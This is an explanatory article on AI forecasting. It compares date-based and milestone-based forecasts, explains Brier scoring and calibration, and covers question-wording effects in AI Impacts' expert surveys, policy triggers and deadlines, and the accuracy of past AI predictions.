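# Dates and milestones in AI forecasts and AI policy

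## What is the difference between forecasting by date and forecasting by milestone?

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. It goes back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes Michie's poll as a forerunner of its own. Forecasts now also come from online platforms and mathematical models of AI progress.

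A forecaster can tie a prediction to a date ("by 2028") or to a milestone ("once models can do the work of a software engineer"). A milestone is a specified event or level of AI ability that people can recognise when it happens, such as a test score or the automation of a job. Rules in laws and company safety policies can likewise start on a date or when a milestone is reached. The two forms carry different information, so converting one into the other requires an easily overlooked assumption about when the milestone will arrive.

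### The parts of a forecast

A full forecast has an event, a time and a probability. Usually the asker fixes two of these and the forecaster supplies the third. For a given event, the forecaster gives a probability for each of several future years in a fixed-years question, or a year for each of several probabilities in a fixed-probabilities question. Both question types produce date-based forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) used both in its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers because the wording affects the answers.

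One event in the survey was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures belong to the same forecast, so two people with the same view could name years two decades apart if they don't state the probability they have in mind.

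A simple date-based forecast comes from Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' predictions. In June 2026, its users gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030.

A milestone-based forecast doesn't need to include a date. For example, Metaculus users estimate an 87% chance that the group that develops the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) will belong to a for-profit corporation. This forecast doesn't specify when AGI will be developed.

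Forecasters can also predict the order in which milestones will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI. The next milestone is an AI that can also replace the company's researchers. The last, three steps later, is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone could accept this order and still expect the Automated Coder in 2027 or in 2050.

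The last form is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given that another has happened. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three. Both periods are counted from the milestone, whenever it comes.

Müller and Bostrom asked both a dated and a conditional question in a questionnaire that 170 experts answered in 2012 and 2013. They too asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but they set a lower bar than the later surveys by defining it as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040. Müller and Bostrom then asked the experts to assume that it would exist at some point, and to say how likely it was that machines far better than every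 human in most professions would follow. Respondents could answer this second question without any opinion on when the first machine would arrive. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

The two forms overlap more than these examples suggest, because most dated forecasts about AI also carry conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project went further in its summer 2026 update, and its dates now hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Because this forecast is conditional, the absence of an Automated Coder in 2035 would count for little against it if governments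 had slowed the work down.

Forecasters can also mean different things by the same event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

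### Settling and scoring a forecast

Checking whether a forecast came true requires a written definition of what counts as true, usually a set of resolution criteria. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows (2026)* sets out the standard pattern, which is a yes-or-no statement plus a rule naming the source that will determine the outcome. Some milestones are easy to define this way. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by the end of August 2026. Others are harder, such as Khoja's question of whether AIs would "meaningfully outperform" most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. People could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully" means, so Khoja specified that beating expert human forecasters who work without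 AI help would count as a yes.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can resolve "reaching AGI" cleanly, so forecasting platforms substitute something narrower that they can check. The narrower target is easier to hit, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in surveys that use a broader definition. Part of the gap then comes from forecasting different events, even though it looks like a disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

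The most common way to grade a resolved forecast is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines the score for one forecast as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they really believe.

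Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and seven of them arrive. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the seven that arrive and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the three that don't, so the average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Forecasting 50% for every milestone would have given the same average, and forecasting 70% would have given a lower one, 0.21.

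The problem there was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, researchers sort forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of events that came true. A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 100% to ten events, nine of which happen, and 0% to ten others, one of which happens. The score is 0.10, which is excellent and only slightly worse than the 0.09 that 90% and 10% would have earned. But anyone who had bet everything on one of the "certain" events would have had a one in ten chance of losing it all. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, for example by giving 50% to every event in a set where half come true.

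Forecasts by date are also hard to compare because an event gets easier to predict as it approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) warns that raw Brier scores from forecasts made at different times before an event mix up skill with the ease of the question. A forecast about 2028 made in 2020 should not be judged by the same standard as one made in 2027.

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* illustrates this with the search engine Bing and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Users thought Alphabet's market value was 56% likely to fall if Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% likely to fall if it did not. If Bing stays below 5% and Alphabet's value falls, only the 44% forecast is scored (0.31 on the Brier scale). Likewise, a forecast about what follows AGI can't be scored until AGI exists. This protects the forecaster from blame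 for a wrong date, but a mistaken belief about AGI's consequences can also go untested for decades.

### How the forms convert

The most direct way to get from a milestone to a date is to extrapolate a trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the method as choosing an indicator, estimating how fast it changes, and solving for the date at which it crosses a threshold. The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update includes a small example based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, puts the present speed-up at 2 times and guesses that the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to 20 times. He assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic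 suggest a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would put the same milestone about 15 months away, in the autumn of 2027.

Forecast dates can shift by much more than half a year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter in the original AI Futures Model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether growth in the length of task that an AI can complete speeds up over time.

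Getting from a conditional forecast to a date takes one more step. Call the milestone X and the thing that follows it Y. For each year in which X might arrive, multiply the chance that X arrives in that year by the chance that Y follows in the time left, and add up the results:

P(Y by year T) = Σ P(X arrives in year t) × P(Y follows within T − t years of X)

In an invented example, X is an AI that can do all of a company's programming, and Y is superintelligence. A forecaster gives X a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028. She thinks that whenever X arrives, Y has a 40% chance of following one year later and a 20% chance two years later. How likely is Y by the end of 2029?

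| X arrives in | Chance of that | Years left | Chance that Y follows in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2 | 40% + 20% = 60% | 12% |
| 2028 | 20% | 1 | 40% | 8% |

The total is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 20%. Suppose progress is slower than she expected, and she moves both of her dates for X back by a year. If X arrives in 2028, Y still has one year to follow, which contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If X arrives in 2029, there is no time left for Y to follow. Her forecast for Y by the end of 2029 falls from 20% to 8%, even though she has not changed her mind about what X leads to.

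A date forecast combines a belief about speed with a belief about consequences, and readers can't tell from the single number how much each contributes. A second forecaster might think X twice as likely in each year (40% and 40%) and Y half as likely to follow (20% within one year, 30% within two). His forecast for the end of 2029 is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 20%, the same as the first forecaster's. But if X arrives in 2027, her forecast rises to 60% and his only to 30%. If 2027 ends without X, hers drops to 10% and his to about 13%. They would probably want quite different preparations, despite giving the same date forecast.

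In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues try to identify such differences before events reveal them. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and drew up 75 questions about nearer-term events whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk.

The formula assumes that Y cannot come without X, and that the delay between them does not depend on when X arrives. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because if X arrives later, far more computing power may be available by then. Modellers avoid this assumption by running simulations. In the AI Futures Project's version, each run has its own date for the Automated Coder and its own interval to the later milestones. When Halstead decided that the model was too confident about an early Automated Coder, he reweighted the runs to match his own view of that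 date, which also changed his dates for the later milestones.

In real surveys, the two beliefs have changed separately. Between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one that Grace and colleagues report, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI stayed at 10%, and the figure for thirty years after stayed at 60%. Medians of round numbers can hide some changes, and the respondents were not all the same people. Still, the results suggest that researchers came to expect AI sooner but hardly changed their minds about what it would do next. A survey that had asked only for the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2060 would have shown a rise without showing which belief had changed.

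The same applies to forecasts of harm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the risk from superintelligence this century into the chance that someone builds it this century and the chance that a catastrophe follows. Someone might therefore give a lower figure for "risk by 2100" because they think AI is getting safer, or only because they expect superintelligence to arrive later.

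### Dates and milestones in policy

Policies, like forecasts, can be tied to dates or milestones. Suppose lawmakers want a rule that AI companies must let outsiders test their models before release. They could set a deadline, so that the rule takes effect on 1 January 2028 whatever AI can do by then. They could instead set a trigger, a condition that brings the rule into force, such as the first model that completes a month-long programming project alone. They could add a backstop date to the trigger, so that the rule takes effect on 1 January 2030 if no such model has appeared by then. Or they could just schedule a review, which requires a regulator to examine the evidence on a fixed day and decide then what to do.

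A lawmaker who picks a deadline relies on a date forecast, which combines both kinds of belief. One who picks a trigger doesn't need to know when the milestone will come, but has to be right about what follows it and how soon. Lead time, the time between deciding to start a measure and having it in force, is crucial. In the invented case above, Y has a 40% chance of coming one year after X. If the protective measure takes eighteen months to set up, a trigger at X comes too late whenever that happens, however accurately the lawmaker has described X.

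Sarma and colleagues would tie different policies to different signals. Security measures would respond to demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but the programmes that provide it, such as retraining and unemployment insurance, take years of legislative and administrative work, so that work has to start earlier.

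Sarma and colleagues are wary, however, of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they arrive, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use milestones to prompt a review of existing plans. If AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research, for instance, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their assumptions. The review would begin when the milestone was reached rather than on a set date, and planners would still have to decide how to respond.

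## Does the form of the question change the forecast?

The wording of a question can change an AI forecast by decades. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the surveys Grace and colleagues report. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked nearly identical questions each year, but gave different people different versions of some of them.

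### A year or a probability

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to fixed-years questions throughout and the other half to fixed-probabilities questions. The fixed-years group gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the longest fixed period was 40 years instead of 50, an error from an earlier survey that the organisers kept so that the results would stay comparable. Because the assignment was random, a large gap between the groups' forecasts is almost certainly due to the form of the question rather than to differences between the respondents.

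Respondents to the 2016 survey and later surveys didn't treat fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions as equivalent, though in principle their answers should agree because both forms ask about the same curve. Write F(t) for the probability that a milestone will have arrived within t years. A fixed-years question gives t and asks for F(t), while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability p and asks for the t at which F(t) = p. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" to one and "20 years" to the other. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), reporting on the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the forms logically equivalent, except that three questions of each kind pick out different points on the curve.

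The raw answers show this most clearly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 data and listed what respondents typed before anyone processed it. These are the median answers for HLMI:

| Chance of HLMI | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 5 years | within 10 years |
| 30% | not asked | within 20 years |
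| 50% | within 20 years | within 40 years |
| 90% | within 50 years | not reached within 40 years |

The fixed-years group put HLMI twice as far away as the other group did at both points where the columns can be compared. The processed results show the same ratio, with a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 in the other.

The effect also appears for nearer milestones. When asked about machines that could replace retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

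A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, found a similar gap in a 2019 survey of researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a somewhat easier milestone. Fixed-probabilities questions produced 57% shorter timelines. When the team tested respondents' backgrounds and the features of the survey together, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of the date a person gave.

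The 2016 evidence is weaker on its own. The regression in that survey implies that fixed-probabilities questions produced timelines roughly 29% shorter, with a p-value of 0.04, so chance could more easily explain the gap. But the difference was in the same direction in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, which makes a fluke very unlikely.

The 17-year gap between the two question forms is larger than the most widely noticed change in these surveys, the 13-year move in the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047. That move still looks real, because AI Impacts gave the two forms equal weight in both years, and even the fixed-years group of 2023 expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the two groups of 2022 combined (37 years). A change between two surveys that use the same question forms is therefore more trustworthy than the date in either survey.

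### From three answers to one date

No respondent was asked to endorse 2047, which comes out of two steps of arithmetic. AI Impacts began by fitting a curve to each person's three answers. It used the gamma distribution, whose curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 100%. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

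Suppose a respondent's answers match the fixed-years medians above: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. When k is 1, the formula becomes F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). With θ at 58 years, it gives 16%, 29% and 50%, which is close to the last two answers but too high for the first. It also gives a 90% chance within about 134 years, although the respondent gave no forecast beyond 40 years.

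AI Impacts then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year, and the averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. An average like this may not match anyone's forecast. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and the headline would be that experts see an even chance by 2050.

Adamczewski objects to both steps. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points, and some fits are poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, the pooled forecast barely changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

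The choice of average matters more. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, gives lower chances in the near future and higher ones later on, because a minority with extreme views pulls the mean towards itself. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of everyone's k and the median of everyone's θ, and cite evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate. It hardly changed their 50% date, but it made the curve steeper, so the early and late dates moved closer together. These choices therefore matter mostly to people who use dates other than the 50% one, such as a planner who cares about the 10% date.

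### Why might the two forms differ?

The surveys show that the form of the question matters, but not why. One possibility is that a fixed-probabilities question implies that the milestone will arrive. A respondent who is asked how many years it will take for HLMI to become 90% likely is expected to give a number. Sceptics could write "never", and some did (AI Impacts recorded it as 100 million years), but the wording doesn't suggest that answer. On a fixed-years question, a sceptic can enter a small percentage.

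The years in the question may also act as a hint. Someone with no firm view who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might take these as the sensible range and spread their probabilities across it. The fixed-probabilities group gets no such hint. A survey could test this by giving some people 5, 10 and 20 years instead and checking whether their probability curve shifts.

A general reluctance to state extreme probabilities can explain only part of why the fixed-years group gave later forecasts. It would lower that group's high percentages and so delay the late part of the curve. But it would also raise the low percentages, which should make the 10% point come earlier, and in the HLMI answers that point came later too.

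In psychological research outside AI, Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, compared people who assigned probabilities to given statements with people who gave a range of values for a given probability. People doing the second task were much more overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow. A fixed-probabilities question resembles that task because the respondent supplies the years for 10% and 90%, so there is some reason to suspect that those years are too close together.

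But it doesn't explain why the whole forecast moves. In both HLMI groups, the median wait for a 50% chance was four times the wait for a 10% chance (20 years against 5, and 40 against 10). At least in this part of the curve, the fixed-probabilities answers are earlier but not proportionally narrower. The experiments also used general-knowledge questions whose answers someone could look up, whereas nobody knows yet when HLMI will arrive.

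Research on predicting one's own work has found an effect in the opposite direction. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) compared asking how long a given amount of work would take with asking how much work someone could do in a given time. The title of their paper describes a person who needs five minutes to read two pages but who, given five minutes, expects to read four. In that example, the person is more optimistic when the time is named. The closest equivalent in the AI surveys is the fixed-years question, which produced the slower forecasts. The comparison is loose, since a probability isn't an amount of work and HLMI isn't a task the respondent will carry out. Still, because the two effects run in opposite directions, the finding shouldn't be used to explain the AI result.

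The date/delay effect can't explain the gap between the two forms of the AI Impacts question. Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) found that people discount a future reward less steeply when they see its calendar date than when they see the length of the wait, but both forms of the question count years from the day of the survey. The effect could still matter when someone compares a survey question about "the next 10 years" with a forecasting platform's question about "2036".

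In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form of the question is better, and in the 2023 survey they again write that they do not know whether one is more accurate. They weight the two equally, which is reasonable without a reason to prefer either, but it is not evidence that the truth lies in between. They also treat these effects as a reason to trust the forecasts less overall, since an answer that changes with the question's wording is a poor guide to the future. As an extreme case, they cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

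Anyone with the raw answers from 2016 could now at least partly answer the accuracy question by scoring one group against the other. Respondents gave probabilities for the following ten years, which ended in the summer of 2026, and the outcomes for many of the milestones are now known. But AI moved faster in that decade than most people expected, so the form that draws out earlier dates will score well whether or not it helps people think more clearly.

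### All tasks or all occupations

Changing the description of the milestone has a larger effect than changing the form of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL arrives when unaided machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to think about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

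An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found the reverse in all three surveys:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
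| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates in 2023 is about four times the gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. The dates are only ten years apart at the 10% level, but the wait for FAOL is between three and four times the wait for HLMI at both levels.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main reason. In 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%, the FAOL forecast is still below 20%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to believe that it had at least a 60% chance of blocking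 automation that would otherwise have arrived by then (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). It would be odd for AI researchers to be that pessimistic and not mention it elsewhere.

The earlier questions may also explain the difference. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen. After giving a distant year for that job, they could hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. The people asked about HLMI never had to think of the hardest task. This explanation seems the most plausible, and AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about FAOL without the earlier questions. If it is right, respondents may have considered the FAOL date more carefully than the HLMI date.

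Respondents may also have read the questions differently than intended. While testing the survey on volunteers, the team got the impression that some people might include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The answers about which jobs would be automated last give this only limited support. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which does involve physical work, came third with 56.

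Some people may also have predicted when employers would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The phrase "automation of labor" brings layoffs to mind more readily than "machine intelligence" does. Adoption usually takes longer than invention, so this misreading would make the predicted date later, consistent with the difference in forecasts, but there is no way to tell from the survey how many people made it.

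The journal version of the survey includes another rough check on the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated that pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much nearer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the earlier date is right, because each projection covers one area of AI, and neither milestone can be reached until the slowest area reaches human level. The method also assumes a constant pace, although most respondents said progress had accelerated during their careers.

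The FAOL date is less reliable in another respect. The longest period in the fixed-years version was 50 years, and the median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance within it. For at least half of that group, the year in which FAOL becomes 50% likely therefore comes from the gamma curve, not from an answer they gave. Adamczewski also found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the probability near zero and another put it near 100%, so few people hold the view that the date 2116 seems to express.

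### Should there be a single headline?

Readers mostly see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the review by Sarma and colleagues follows the same pattern. It lists the 2047 date among its key findings and mentions full automation only in its discussion of the limitations of surveys.

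Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. Together with the switch to medians, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski advises against quoting the middle date alone and suggests saying instead that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 and likely by 2103. Where there is room, the summary should also show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

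Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but it also hides a disagreement nobody has explained. If FAOL respondents were really predicting adoption, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two different events and isn't a forecast of either one. Adamczewski points out that the published HLMI figure already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and that anyone who rejects pooling would have to report those separately too. But those two forms ask about the same event, whereas HLMI and FAOL may not. Until someone finds out why the answers differ, it seems safer to print both the HLMI and FAOL dates, each with the question that produced it.

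## How accurate have dated forecasts of AI been?

The famous AI forecasts of the twentieth century gave dates that were too early. Since 2022, most surveys and forecasting tournaments have produced dates that were too late, with AI reaching milestones sooner than predicted. The heads of AI companies have mostly named dates that were somewhat too early.

### The first predictions

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine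 with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

The field as a whole may have been more careful than these forecasts suggest, though writers often cite them to show that AI researchers are hopeless optimists. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results of Michie's 1972 poll, which asked how many years away human-level AI was. Nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. The figures add up to only 62%, so some people presumably gave no date. Of those who did, about seven in ten chose fifty years or more, which meant 2022 or later and was a far better guess than Simon's 1985.

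*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

People had stated their predictions in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year by which they thought AI was 50% likely, he used that. For a poll he used the median answer, so dozens of respondents could count the same as one person. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged, since the list had about equal numbers of each. This made the predictions comparable, but it treated guesses about partial AI and about superintelligence as forecasts of the same event.

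The predicted years often differed by half a century, so many of them must be wrong by decades. The predictions agreed more on how many years away AI was. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They took this as weak support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, and concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else. They found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

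The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column marked predictions that rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and did not reliably identify who had made them. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, for example, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

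Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The number of predictions is small, but the dates do seem to vary with occupation, and people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest.

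The twenty-year cluster remains after the correction in most groups. Twenty years may have been a sensible guess at some point, so the cluster isn't necessarily a bias, but if forecasts stay twenty years away for decades, forecasters aren't responding much to events. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found that old and newer predictions had similar distributions, and treated this as weak evidence against their accuracy. AI Impacts thought such forecasts were probably too early by decades, and attributed about two decades of the error to optimistic people choosing to work in the field and less than one decade to the difference between public statements and survey answers.

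Armstrong and Sotala's database also included 15 predictions whose dates had passed, all of them wrong because human-level AI hadn't arrived. As long as it hasn't, every forecast that comes due is too early, and nobody can show that a forecast of 2150 is too late. Errors in both directions can be found only in forecasts of milestones that AI has reached, and there were few of those milestones before the 2020s.

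### Forecasts since 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or on other risks. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests about world politics. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to this result and to the scores that AI reached on three tests:

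| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts' 0.84 is hardly better.

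The participants seem to have been too pessimistic only about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated by a factor of more than thirty how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the panel forecast results on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts. The five-year error is less dramatic than it sounds because the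 set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. The experts expected about two correct answers in 2026, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

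In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) dates the three-hour mark to April. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Most of the panel expected slower progress. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so it passed his 2026 figure a year early and almost reached his 2030 figure more than three years early. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited an expert forecast of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems.

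Todd did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year looks about right. His forecast that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. For three of his forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two main reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how scores grow. The rate of improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but it is natural to expect another two-point gain, to 12%.

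Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
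| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
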